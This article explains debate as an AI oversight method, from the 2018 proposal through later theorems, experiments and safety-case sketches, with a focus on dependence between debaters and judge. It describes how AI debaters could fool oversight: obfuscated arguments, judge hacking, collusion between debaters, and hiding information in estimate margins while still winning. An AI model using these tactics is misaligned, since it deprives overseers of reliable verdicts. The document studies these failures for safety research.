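# Debate as a method of AI oversight, and what happens when debaters and judge are not independent

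## What debate is and how its parts can depend on each other

Debate is a method for overseeing AI systems. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question before a judge, who reads the exchange and decides who won. The judge is a person or a model, usually less capable than the debaters. Developers can use the verdict to check a single answer or as a reward for training the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI.

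Debate addresses a problem with how companies train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they rated highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model does the scoring. Both methods need a judge who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A supervisor who doesn't understand the science can't tell whether the report is right, and may reward the model for reports that merely sound right. Researchers call the search for better feedback in such cases scalable oversight. Debate is one candidate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, describes it as using a second superhuman system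 to point out flaws in the output of the first.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving and his co-authors arrive at debate by considering progressively harder tasks. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as sorting pictures. The person can't do others, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. For still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find, so the person also asks the AI system to point out flaws. But a claimed flaw may itself be mistaken, so somebody has to point that out, and continuing this exchange of objections leads to debate. Christiano had already been trying to split hard questions into easier ones that a model could answer honestly, and Irving told Quanta Magazine that debate "became a variant of that scheme".

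In a debate, two debaters see a question and each gives an answer. Their answers may be the same. They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit. A human judge reads everything and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each debater tries only to maximise its own chance of winning.

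Irving and colleagues give a toy example in which the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who decided before Bob's last reply would have missed a fact that mattered. The debate follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments and counterarguments, and it leaves out others, such as those about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. Irving and colleagues argue that a path chosen by two strong opponents is still evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game between them.

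All of this depends on the premise that telling a lie in a debate is harder than refuting one. The three authors treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies that neither debater can improve on alone), and they support this hope with an analogy to complexity theory. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) restate the premise more practically, saying that a debater won't get away with a claim that its opponent can convincingly refute in the eyes of the judge. This requires the opponent to find the flaw and the judge to recognize it.

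### One debate over a program

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran debates about whether a program solves a competitive-programming problem. In one debate, the problem gives two numbers, n and s, and asks for a rooted tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. A node's subtree size is the number of nodes at or below it. For some values of s, no such tree exists. The first debater wrote a program that rejected s as too small only when s was less than n.

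That check is too loose. The root's subtree contains all n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 nodes adds at least 1, so the sum is at least n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1. With three nodes the minimum is 5, but the program accepts requests for 3 and 4.

The judge, a smaller model, first saw the program without a debate. It traced the three sample inputs from the problem statement and one trivial case, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. In the debate, a second model argued that the check ignored the 2n − 1 minimum. The judge worked out the bound itself, then tried n = 3 with s = 3, which neither debater had run, and found that the program produced a tree whose sum was 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. It then correctly rejected the program, which passes only four of the ten hidden tests.

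The premise fits code well. A program is correct only if it works on every permitted input, and nobody can try them all, but a single failing input proves it wrong. The judge must still assess the criticism correctly. In another of these debates, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail when n = 0. The judge rejected the warning, citing a special case for n = 0 that the program did not contain, and reported 99 per cent confidence.

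### The formats

Researchers run debates under different rules, and the rules affect what a result means.

With **assigned sides**, the experimenter tells one debater to argue that the tree program is right and the other that it is wrong, regardless of what either would have concluded unprompted. Michael and colleagues did this with human debaters and questions about short stories. Assigning sides suits experiments because the debaters always disagree and the experimenter can count how often the correct side wins. But one debater always has to argue for something false. If the tree program had been sound, the second debater would have had to invent an objection.

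The design intended in the 2018 paper gives debaters a **free choice of side**. Both may say that the tree program is wrong and compete to explain the error better. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a halfway version called open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other is assigned the opposite one.

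The tree debate was a **proposer-critic debate**, in which a proposer writes an answer and a critic assesses it. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree, and both debaters can win. Their critics still objected to correct programs in 3 to 11 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, usually after tracing the code wrongly. For mathematics problems, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, instead reward the critic more the more often the judge rejects the solution. This critic gains nothing by agreeing, even when its prompt tells it to confirm correct solutions.

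**Consultancy** is the usual baseline for debate. A single adviser, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced it with a consultant who had to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, while the judge asked questions. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge saw as much argument per round as in a debate. They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, where a person also faces one expert whom they can't trust. For the tree program, a consultant would explain why the code works, and the judge would have only its own spot checks to test that explanation.

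This baseline is easier to beat than it sounds, because the experimenter forces the consultant to mislead the judge half the time. Open consultancy avoids this by letting the consultant argue for the answer it actually favours. It is also closer to ordinary use, since, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. Double consultancy, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes as a comparison, isolates the value of replying. The judge reads a case for each side, but neither adviser answers the other. If debate does better than double consultancy, the gain comes from refutation, but if it only does better than a single consultant, the judge may simply have needed to hear both sides.

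### Training, one-off checks and group discussion

Elasky and colleagues held one debate per program to label it right or wrong, and did not train any model on the outcomes. The 2018 proposal was to train a model through debate beforehand, so that in everyday use it could answer without debating.

In Google DeepMind's 2026 training experiments, one model plays both roles. As Alice it solves a mathematics problem, and as Bob it criticises the solution. A weaker judge, which stays fixed throughout training, votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The rewards add up to one instead of zero, but the incentives are the same as in a zero-sum game. Training then updates the model using the rewards from both roles, and the cycle repeats. This is self-play,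 the technique used to train the strongest programs for Go and chess.

The difference between one-off debates and training matters when the judge has a weakness. In a one-off debate, a judge that falls for confident prose gives some wrong verdicts. In training, those verdicts also reward the debaters for confident prose, so they get better at producing it. Good results from one-off debates are therefore only limited evidence about training. Kenton and colleagues made this point about their own 2024 experiments, which involved no training, whereas debate theory predicts accurate supervision only once training has converged.

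A separate line of research uses the word debate for a quite different method, multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds and then usually take a majority vote. There is no judge to persuade, and no model gains from another's mistake. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested how much the discussion contributes. With five copies of a small Qwen model, average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 72 per cent for a single copy, 77 per cent for a vote without discussion and 74 per cent for the best set-up with discussion. *Debate or Vote* also proves, for an idealised model of agents that update on each other's answers, that discussion does not change the expected belief in the right answer. These results are a good reason to try voting before discussion, but they have little bearing on debate before a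 judge, where the critic's job is to bring up something the judge had missed.

### Three kinds of dependence

How much a critic helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the judge. Suppose a judge alone misses one wrong program in ten, and so does a critic. If their misses are unrelated, and the judge accepts every valid objection, only one wrong program in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same programs, one in ten still gets through, and the critic has added only work and a false sense of safety. Entanglement is any dependence between the parties that makes their checks weaker than they look, and the tree program can illustrate three kinds.

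The parties may share errors. If the proposer and the critic had both learned, wrongly, that the smallest possible sum is n, the critic would accept the faulty check and approve the program. A judge with the same error would approve it too, and further rounds wouldn't help because no one would object. Two models can share errors in this way without communicating if they learned from the same data. Copies of one model don't always make the same mistakes, though. In the real tree debate, the proposer and the critic were the same model, Qwen3.5-122B, and the critic still caught the error. Checking a solution is a different task from writing one. Across Elasky and colleagues' experiments, models that solved 60 to 74 per cent of problems correctly classified 76 to 91 per cent of proposed solutions.

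One party may also shape another's judgment. A proposer who presents the tree program with a few worked examples has suggested which examples to check. In 35 to 70 per cent of the cases where judges in these experiments accepted faulty code, they had run only the tests that a debater had put in the transcript. Critics were influenced too, and adopted the proposer's framing of the problem in at least 85 per cent of their mistaken approvals. These rates are rough, because a single model labelled the transcripts and no person checked its labels, but the pattern is clear. Debaters can have this influence without any bad intent, but training can strengthen it by rewarding any phrasing that sways the judge, whether or not the argument is sound.

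Finally, the parties may share interests. Suppose a developer, worried about aggressive critics, rewards both debaters whenever both appear honest. The proposer and the critic can then both earn the reward by agreeing that the tree program is fine. *AI safety via debate* considers this change and rejects it because, without an independent definition of honesty, the debaters could collude on false statements that sound consistent. The proposer-critic rules that let both debaters win leave room for similar collusion. This does no harm in a one-off check, where nobody receives a reward, but using those rules to set rewards in training could reward the debaters for agreeing.

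The word entanglement, in this sense, comes from the Delegation Risk Framework's *Entanglements*, part of a website about delegating work to AI systems. *Entanglements* calls the three kinds passive, active and adversarial, and illustrates them with a clerk who prepares cases and a reviewer who approves them. In passive entanglement, the two may overlook the same frauds because they learned from the same manual. In active entanglement, the clerk's summary may influence what the reviewer notices. In adversarial entanglement, the two may have tacitly agreed, after years together, that the reviewer approves the clerk's cases without checking them properly.

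Research papers rarely use these labels. Their terms are narrower, and each refers to something that an experimenter can try to measure:

- Correlated errors are mistakes that two models make on the same questions more often than chance would produce. This is passive entanglement.
- Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text, or text from its own model family. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 as a weaker debater than its abilities suggested, and suspected this cause. The dependence starts in a shared origin but works by colouring the judge's reading, so it is partly passive and partly active.
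- Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of by being right. It mostly fits under active entanglement, although a clerk who has learned exactly how to word a case for approval appears on the website as an adversarial example.
- Collusion means that debaters, or debaters and judge, act for a common interest against the purpose of the debate. This is adversarial entanglement.

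### Independence from opposed incentives

Organisations usually get an independent check by using a separate checker, such as an auditor from another firm. The Delegation Risk Framework's *AI Debate and Entanglement* calls this structural independence and contrasts it with the functional independence that debate aims for. Debate tries to create independence through incentives, so the debaters can be copies of one model, as long as each wins only when the other loses.

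"AI safety via debate" (2018) gives a good reason for making the debaters copies of the same model. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he can't refute, and giving both the same weights keeps them evenly matched. The paper also suggests letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which would make an intentional lie trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Similarity between the debaters therefore helps against deliberate deception. If Alice knows that the tree program is broken and hides it, Bob knows it too and has a strong incentive to tell the judge.

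When the flaw in the tree program is an honest mistake, opposed rewards still give the critic an incentive to look for it, but whether the critic finds the 2n − 1 bound depends on the model's knowledge, which the proposer shares. Choosing a critic from a different developer might reduce this overlap, but the critic and proposer might then differ in strength. The recent experiments provide little evidence about this tradeoff, because in all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings the debaters and the judge came from the same developer, and the 2026 training runs at Google DeepMind used a Gemini judge for Gemini debaters.

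## What the theory guarantees and what it assumes

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and proved that it can let a weak judge answer questions far harder than it could answer alone, assuming the debaters play perfectly. Most later theory is an attempt to replace these perfect players with debaters closer to real models.

### From checking answers to judging debates

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by the resources needed to answer them. The class P contains the questions a program can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. *AI safety via debate* models the judge as a polynomial-time program H that returns true or false, so a judge working alone can settle only questions in P.

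Suppose Alice may now give the judge a proposed solution x. The judge only has to check it, so the question becomes whether some x makes H(q, x) true. Questions of this form make up the class NP, and many of them seem much harder to solve than to check, as with a large sudoku. If Bob then sees x and gives a reply y before the judge evaluates H(q, x, y), Alice can force a win exactly when some x makes H(q, x, y) true for every y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

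A judge who can follow only short computations can referee a dispute about an exponentially long one if the debaters repeatedly halve the part in dispute. Suppose Alice claims that a program outputs "yes" after 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and Bob disagrees. Alice states what the program's memory contains at the halfway point, and Bob says which half of the run she got wrong. She then states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 100 halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. A program with polynomial memory passes through at most exponentially many states before it repeats itself, so the number of halvings is always polynomial.

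The 2018 paper applies the same idea to counting prime numbers. In a small version, the question is how many primes there are from 0 to 15. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. In each round she has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
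| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 3 in 8–15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 in 8–11, 1 in 12–15 | 2 in 8–11 |
| 8 to 11 | 2 | 1 in 8–9, 1 in 10–11 | 1 in 8–9 |
| 8 to 9 | 1 | 0 at 8, 1 at 9 | 9 is prime |

The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3 and gives Bob the win, having checked four small sums and only one of the sixteen numbers. Because Alice's counts have to add up, a false total always leaves at least one false half for Bob to pick. If she had answered six and split it honestly, every branch would have ended in a true statement and Bob could not have won. For the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take only 100 rounds.

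But Bob has to pick a false half every time. If Alice's argument contains one false leaf and Bob guesses at each step, he has a 1 in 16 chance of reaching it here and a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance in the larger debate. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and his co-authors call the result an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

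### How much the judge has to read

Human attention is scarce, so it matters how much of a debate the judge must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict every time.

Their protocol treats the disputed computation as a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂ s bits to identify the gate, then three more for its output and two inputs. The same method reduces what the judge must read in the 2018 debates, which end with the judge running a polynomial-time computation. Alice can write out that computation too, and Bob can point to a gate with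 an incorrect output. The judge therefore needs to read only on the order of log n bits to decide a PSPACE problem for an n-bit question.

No judge can do much better. With k readings of one bit each, a judge can reach fewer than 2ᵏ different places, so it needs about log₂ n readings when the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question. Choosing the readings at random saves at most about three.

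Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the judge needs to read around 20 bits of the debate transcript for a question a million bits long. That is the minimum, since 2²⁰ is about a million. The number their protocol guarantees depends on the size of the circuit that computes the answer, and is 43 for a circuit with a trillion gates. This is still small, but a bit of transcript conveys much less than a considered human opinion, and the judge has to read each bit correctly. The results also assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether such low numbers are possible without it.

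### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who were testing debate at OpenAI with people as debaters and judges, reported a serious problem for limited debaters. In debates about physics puzzles, those defending a wrong answer could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but the honest one couldn't point to the mistake. Researchers call this the **obfuscated-arguments problem**.

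Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a huge number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. Suppose Alice claims that it has no prime factors. She picks some number X and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob can use a standard test to prove that RSA-2048 is not prime, so he knows at least one of her claims is false. To say which, he would have to narrow down where the factors lie, and if he could do that for any X, he could factor the number.

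Alice's opponent can tell the judge only that there is a mistake somewhere in her argument. Alice can say the same about a long honest argument. If the judge checks a few steps, they will all be correct in the honest argument and very probably all correct in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone, because a proof that a test works looks quite different from Alice's bare assertions. In the physics debates they found no such difference, and they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying.

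Alice can do this without being cleverer than Bob or knowing where the flaw is. That undermines a safeguard from the 2018 proposal, which was to let each debater read the other's internal activations. Bob can't read the location of the flaw in Alice's activations if she doesn't know it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if checking it at random would expose a flaw. Random checks can do this if the argument is short compared with the computation available, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion is wrong only if many steps are wrong. Each of the two main replies to the problem relies on one of these conditions.

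### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) restricts the arguments to ones that Bob has the resources to check in full. It represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers one question at a time. The debaters predict the oracle's answers, while the judge gets them by asking people.

In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier steps it relies on, and the judge checks only that step. If the full reasoning takes T steps, the honest debater can win with about T log T steps of work, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions put to people stays constant as T grows. The name "doubly-efficient" refers to the limited work required of both the honest debater and the judge.

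Competition between debaters is essential when the question depends on human judgement. A theorem from 1992 shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true answer in PSPACE, but the method needs the exact code of the computation in dispute, and nobody has the code for human judgement. The theorem is false for computations that consult a black box, and having two provers compete is a way around that.

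The protocol also uses **cross-examination**, in which the judge or a debater can question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. Barnes and Christiano introduced this to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguity. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that there are five primes between 0 and 10, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if challenged on the first range, or 5 and 7 if challenged on the second. Each answer is fine by itself, but the debater decides what "between" means only after hearing the challenge. A separate copy that doesn't know which range the opponent challenged can't adjust its definition to fit.

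The paper has a second version of the protocol for questions of judgement, on which people often disagree. Its example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. When Alice leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw, she has to estimate what share of people would agree that the flaw is there, say three quarters. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge polls a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to it.

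Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore requires that if all the human response probabilities shift by a small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount. An average over many people easily meets this condition, but a result that depends on whether an odd or even number of people said yes does not, because one changed answer reverses it. The number of human answers needed grows with K². The honest debater wins at least three debates in five, and repeating the debate can raise that rate.

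A constant number of samples can still be large. With K = 1, the formula in the published protocol gives about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step, assuming its logarithm is natural. The exact figure isn't important, because the researchers also checked a version of the theorem with different constants in the proof language Lean. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a handful of raters will be enough.

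The theory also assumes that the debaters can predict human answers very accurately, though the authors ask whether approximate predictions would be enough. It further assumes that people could check the argument step by step if they had the time. This holds for a long contract, where every clause has to be right, but not for the larger prime-counting debate, because nobody could write out all 2¹⁰⁰ leaves.

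### Prover-estimator debate

The other reply allows arguments too large to write out, but requires them to be robust. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras developed it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and the debate continues there until it reaches something a person can check.

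In the RSA example, Bob could say that each of Alice's two claims has a 50 per cent chance of being true. To beat him, Alice would have to know which side of X the factors lie on. She doesn't know this either, so under these rules her ignorance no longer helps her.

The theorem covers claims that have a suitably stable breakdown into subclaims, meaning one where small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. For these claims, the honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. A chain of a thousand steps with one hidden flaw isn't stable, because Bob would give each step a probability of 99.9 per cent, and the gap between that and certainty is too small to debate usefully.

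*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out two further limits. First, the guarantee holds on average over a range of questions, so debaters at equilibrium may still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. Second, Bob has a winning reply to any dishonest strategy of Alice's, but the right reply may depend on her strategy in complicated ways. If her strategy changes during training, Bob has to keep adapting.

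In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play this game. Each debate started from the claim that a given option was the right answer to a question about a passage several thousand words long. Both players were copies of a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 checked the final subclaims. The estimator was trained to match its probabilities to these verdicts, and the prover was rewarded for finding subclaims where the estimator was wrong and for reaching correct answers.

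The prover and estimator learned very little. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60 per cent without a clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. Runs with 3- and 8-billion-parameter models did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator assigned nearly all of them probabilities close to 50 per cent.

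Guan and Hou's experiment shows that models as small as its 1-billion-parameter prover can't yet do the basic tasks the protocol needs, such as splitting a claim sensibly. Guan and Hou see a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and say that the failure isn't merely a matter of scale, but their results don't establish this. The prover hardly moved away from its starting behaviour, so the experiment gives little evidence about how a prover that had learned the game would play. The debates were also shallow and contained no planted hidden flaws, so the experiment didn't test obfuscation.

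### Sampling instead of searching

Li and colleagues also propose a replacement that covers the same class of problems. Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of 99 published papers support it, and she says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support the assumption. Even if Bob has no idea which ones they are, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of finding a false claim.

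If Alice instead says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her, one mistake is enough to overturn the majority, and a random check would usually miss it. Bob can then show that her argument is too sensitive to a single mistake, and she loses immediately, so she has to present robust arguments.

The sensitivity measure ρ comes from query complexity theory, where it is called *fractional block sensitivity*. Roughly, 1/ρ is the chance that Bob samples a false subclaim when he samples in the best way and Alice has hidden her errors as well as possible. For the 66 papers, ρ is about 4, and for an argument in which all n steps must be true, it is n. If the debate goes through d levels before reaching a person, Bob catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ per run. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 runs would catch a false answer 95 per cent of the time.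 Checking every leaf of a tree with 99 branches at each of five levels would take about 9.5 billion human judgements.

The guarantee now applies to each individual question. Both debaters also have a dominant honest strategy, one that works regardless of what the other does. Alice still has to be able to find a robust breakdown and solve every subclaim she puts forward.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same breakdown if people are a black box that can only answer questions. Any such protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ human answers. The query-complexity paper needs only 20 readings because it assumes Bob has the power to find the error, whereas here he may have to find it by chance. The obfuscation problem remains for a sensitive argument with a flaw that nobody can locate.

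### A judge who is wrong in a predictable way

Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate believes that 1 is prime but is right about the other fifteen numbers. Alice can then answer seven, put the extra prime at 1 and win, because the rest of her count is true. If she honestly answers six, Bob can steer the debate down to the number 1 and beat her. A judge that is right about 94 per cent of the leaves can therefore decide every debate wrongly if the dishonest debater knows its one mistake.

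Voudouris, Witte and Akata take up this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), they consider it crucial how the judge performs in the worst case, over all the claims that an adversary could steer the debate towards. A good average score on typical claims doesn't establish good worst-case performance. They also predict that if a panel of judges shares a bias, a majority vote will preserve the error and adding judges won't help, which limits the use of juries as a remedy.

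None of the theorems above protects against such errors, because they assume that the human answer at a leaf is correct. Doubly-efficient debate allows for disagreement between people, but if three quarters of them wrongly believe that a caffeine study is flawed, Alice wins by correctly predicting that three quarters will say so. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether their results extend to an oracle that is wrong on some questions.

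Repeated sampling also makes small judge errors matter. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, a single failed check exposes a false answer, because an honest Alice never fails a check when the judge is always right. But if the judge wrongly rejected one true leaf in a thousand, an honest Alice would fail at least one check in 3,000 runs about 95 per cent of the time. Anyone who builds this system would need to tolerate some failed checks, and the published proof doesn't establish how many.

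### The safety case as a chain of premises

Buhl and colleagues' 2025 sketch shows what would have to be true, beyond the theorems, for debate to make a real system safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system won't cause serious harm in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate, and the argument then needs four premises:

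1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent doesn't become much less honest once it is in use. Continued training is supposed to ensure this.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The theorems bear mainly on the second premise. Elasky and colleagues note that the case needs both a trusted reward signal from debate and assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. Convergence and exploration belong to the first premise. Training has to settle close to the equilibrium the theorem describes, and the model has to try the better strategies, since training can't reward strategies the model never tries. Guan and Hou's models failed at this stage.

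The fourth premise has to cover any dishonesty that the others don't rule out. Prover-estimator debate, for instance, allows dishonesty on a small fraction of questions. That may be acceptable in research where other people repeat important results, but it would be much harder to accept where a single dishonest action could do irreversible damage.

### Where each guarantee breaks

The table shows which assumption of each theorem fails when the debaters share a blind spot, when the judge errs systematically, and when the players want something other than to win.

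| Result | Debaters share a blind spot | Judge errs systematically | Players don't try to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate decides PSPACE (2018) | Optimal play: Bob doesn't see which branch is false | H is the right test: the debate can end at a leaf the judge gets wrong | Zero-sum play: Bob can pick a true branch on purpose |
| Debate query complexity (2026) | Unlimited debaters: Bob doesn't find the bad gate | Correct reading: one misread bit can reverse the verdict | Bob points to the bad gate: he can choose a sound one |
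| Doubly-efficient debate (2024) | Accurate prediction of human answers: Bob lets a false step pass | Human answers are the truth: the proof certifies the judge's error | Bob objects to false steps: his silence counts as approval |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Bob can find a winning reply: his probabilities contain Alice's mistake | Human answers are the truth | Bob plays his best reply: he can give false estimates |
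| Li and colleagues' protocol (2026) | Alice can solve each subclaim: she gives a wrong answer, though Bob can still expose it | Human answers are the truth | Bob samples as instructed: he can avoid the false subclaims |

The last row is the most encouraging when the debaters are copies of one model. Bob can send a subclaim to the judge without knowing that it is false, so he can still send one that he and Alice both wrongly believe. For simple rules such as a majority vote, an ordinary program could do the sampling, and then Bob's motives wouldn't matter either. But the judge still has to catch the mistake, and if it comes from the same model family and makes the same mistake, it will approve the false subclaim. The parties also have to agree beforehand on how subclaims combine into a conclusion. If they all wrongly believe that a majority of papers settles the matter, sampling won't reveal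 the error.

The theorems all assume that the debaters oppose each other. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that without zero-sum rewards, debaters gain a reason to cooperate, which may reduce accuracy. In doubly-efficient debate, the assumption matters even after training, because the developer then trusts Alice's output as long as Bob doesn't object, with no person involved.

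A debater can also have a goal besides winning. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study this in the version of doubly-efficient debate for varying human answers. The judge has to allow Alice's estimates a small margin of error, which is 1 in 600 when K = 1. Alice can shift her estimates up or down within that margin to give the judge information about a matter the debate was never meant to address. Each shift reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while Alice keeps winning and the verdicts remain correct.

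Holland and colleagues suggest having Bob look for deviations that persist across several rounds, in addition to checking single estimates. This leaves Alice less room to deviate but gives the judge more work. It limits the strategy they studied and doesn't guarantee that a transcript is free of others.

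## Choosing models: errors that debaters and judge share

Anyone building a debate must first choose between using copies of one model and using different models as debaters. Copies are evenly matched but have the same gaps in their knowledge. Two different models may notice more, but the more capable one may win even when it is wrong. The Delegation Risk Framework identifies this as the possible drawback of diverse debaters.

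*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) measures judge accuracy separately from debaters' skill. Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the right answer when a debater faces an identical copy of itself. The paper measures skill by win rate, which is how often a debater beats a different debater. It averages the win rate over both assignments of sides because some answers are easier to defend.

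Swapping sides is also a useful check on a single question. Suppose Alice and Bob are different models and debate the question twice, changing sides in between. If the same answer wins both times, the judge was probably persuaded by the arguments for that answer. If Alice wins both times, the verdict depended on which model was arguing, and the developer shouldn't rely on it. This check requires twice as many debates, and it can't reveal a flaw that neither model knows about.

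### What a second model's knowledge is worth

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, derives a formula for the value of different knowledge. It treats what each model can represent as a region of a larger space, and the judge's standards as a direction in that space. K is the best score the stronger model can reach alone, and η measures how much of what the judge wants lies only within the other model's reach. If debate combines everything the two models know, the gain over the stronger model alone is

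√(K² + η²) − K

With K = 0.8, the gain is 0.006 when η = 0.1 and 0.2 when η = 0.6, so it grows much faster than the extra knowledge does. When the debaters are copies of the same model, η is zero and so is the gain, and Young concludes that debate between them can do no better than RLAIF.

That conclusion is too strong for real models. The formula compares the best outputs after perfect optimisation, when a critic has no mistakes left to find. In the debate about the tree program, a copy of the proposer did find the mistake. Kenton and colleagues also found that self-play prevented the collapse in accuracy they saw under RLAIF, even though both debaters were the same model. The formula is more convincing for facts the model doesn't have, because a copy doesn't have them either.

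Competition can also stop different models from combining their knowledge. Suppose two models each score 1 if they build an answer together, 0.7 if each argues only for its own position, and less if one cooperates while the other doesn't. Each also gets a bonus for arguing its own position. Young proves that once the bonus exceeds 0.3, the difference between 1 and 0.7, both models argue for their own positions and never produce the better answer. This is a reason to doubt that opponents will reveal everything they could work out together, although the game isn't zero-sum, since the models share the main score.

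### What shared misses cost

Suppose the critic misses the flaw in 20 per cent of 200 wrong answers, and the judge, reading alone, would miss it in 30 per cent. If the judge accepts every valid objection, a wrong answer gets through only when both miss the flaw. If their misses are also independent, that happens for 6 per cent of the answers (0.2 × 0.3), or 12.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the general formula for two miss rates p₁ and p₂ whose misses have a correlation of ρ:

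P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. With a correlation of 0.5, this gives

0.06 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.152

About 30 wrong answers now get through instead of 12. The critic misses 40 answers in both cases, but the judge catches only 10 of those instead of 28.

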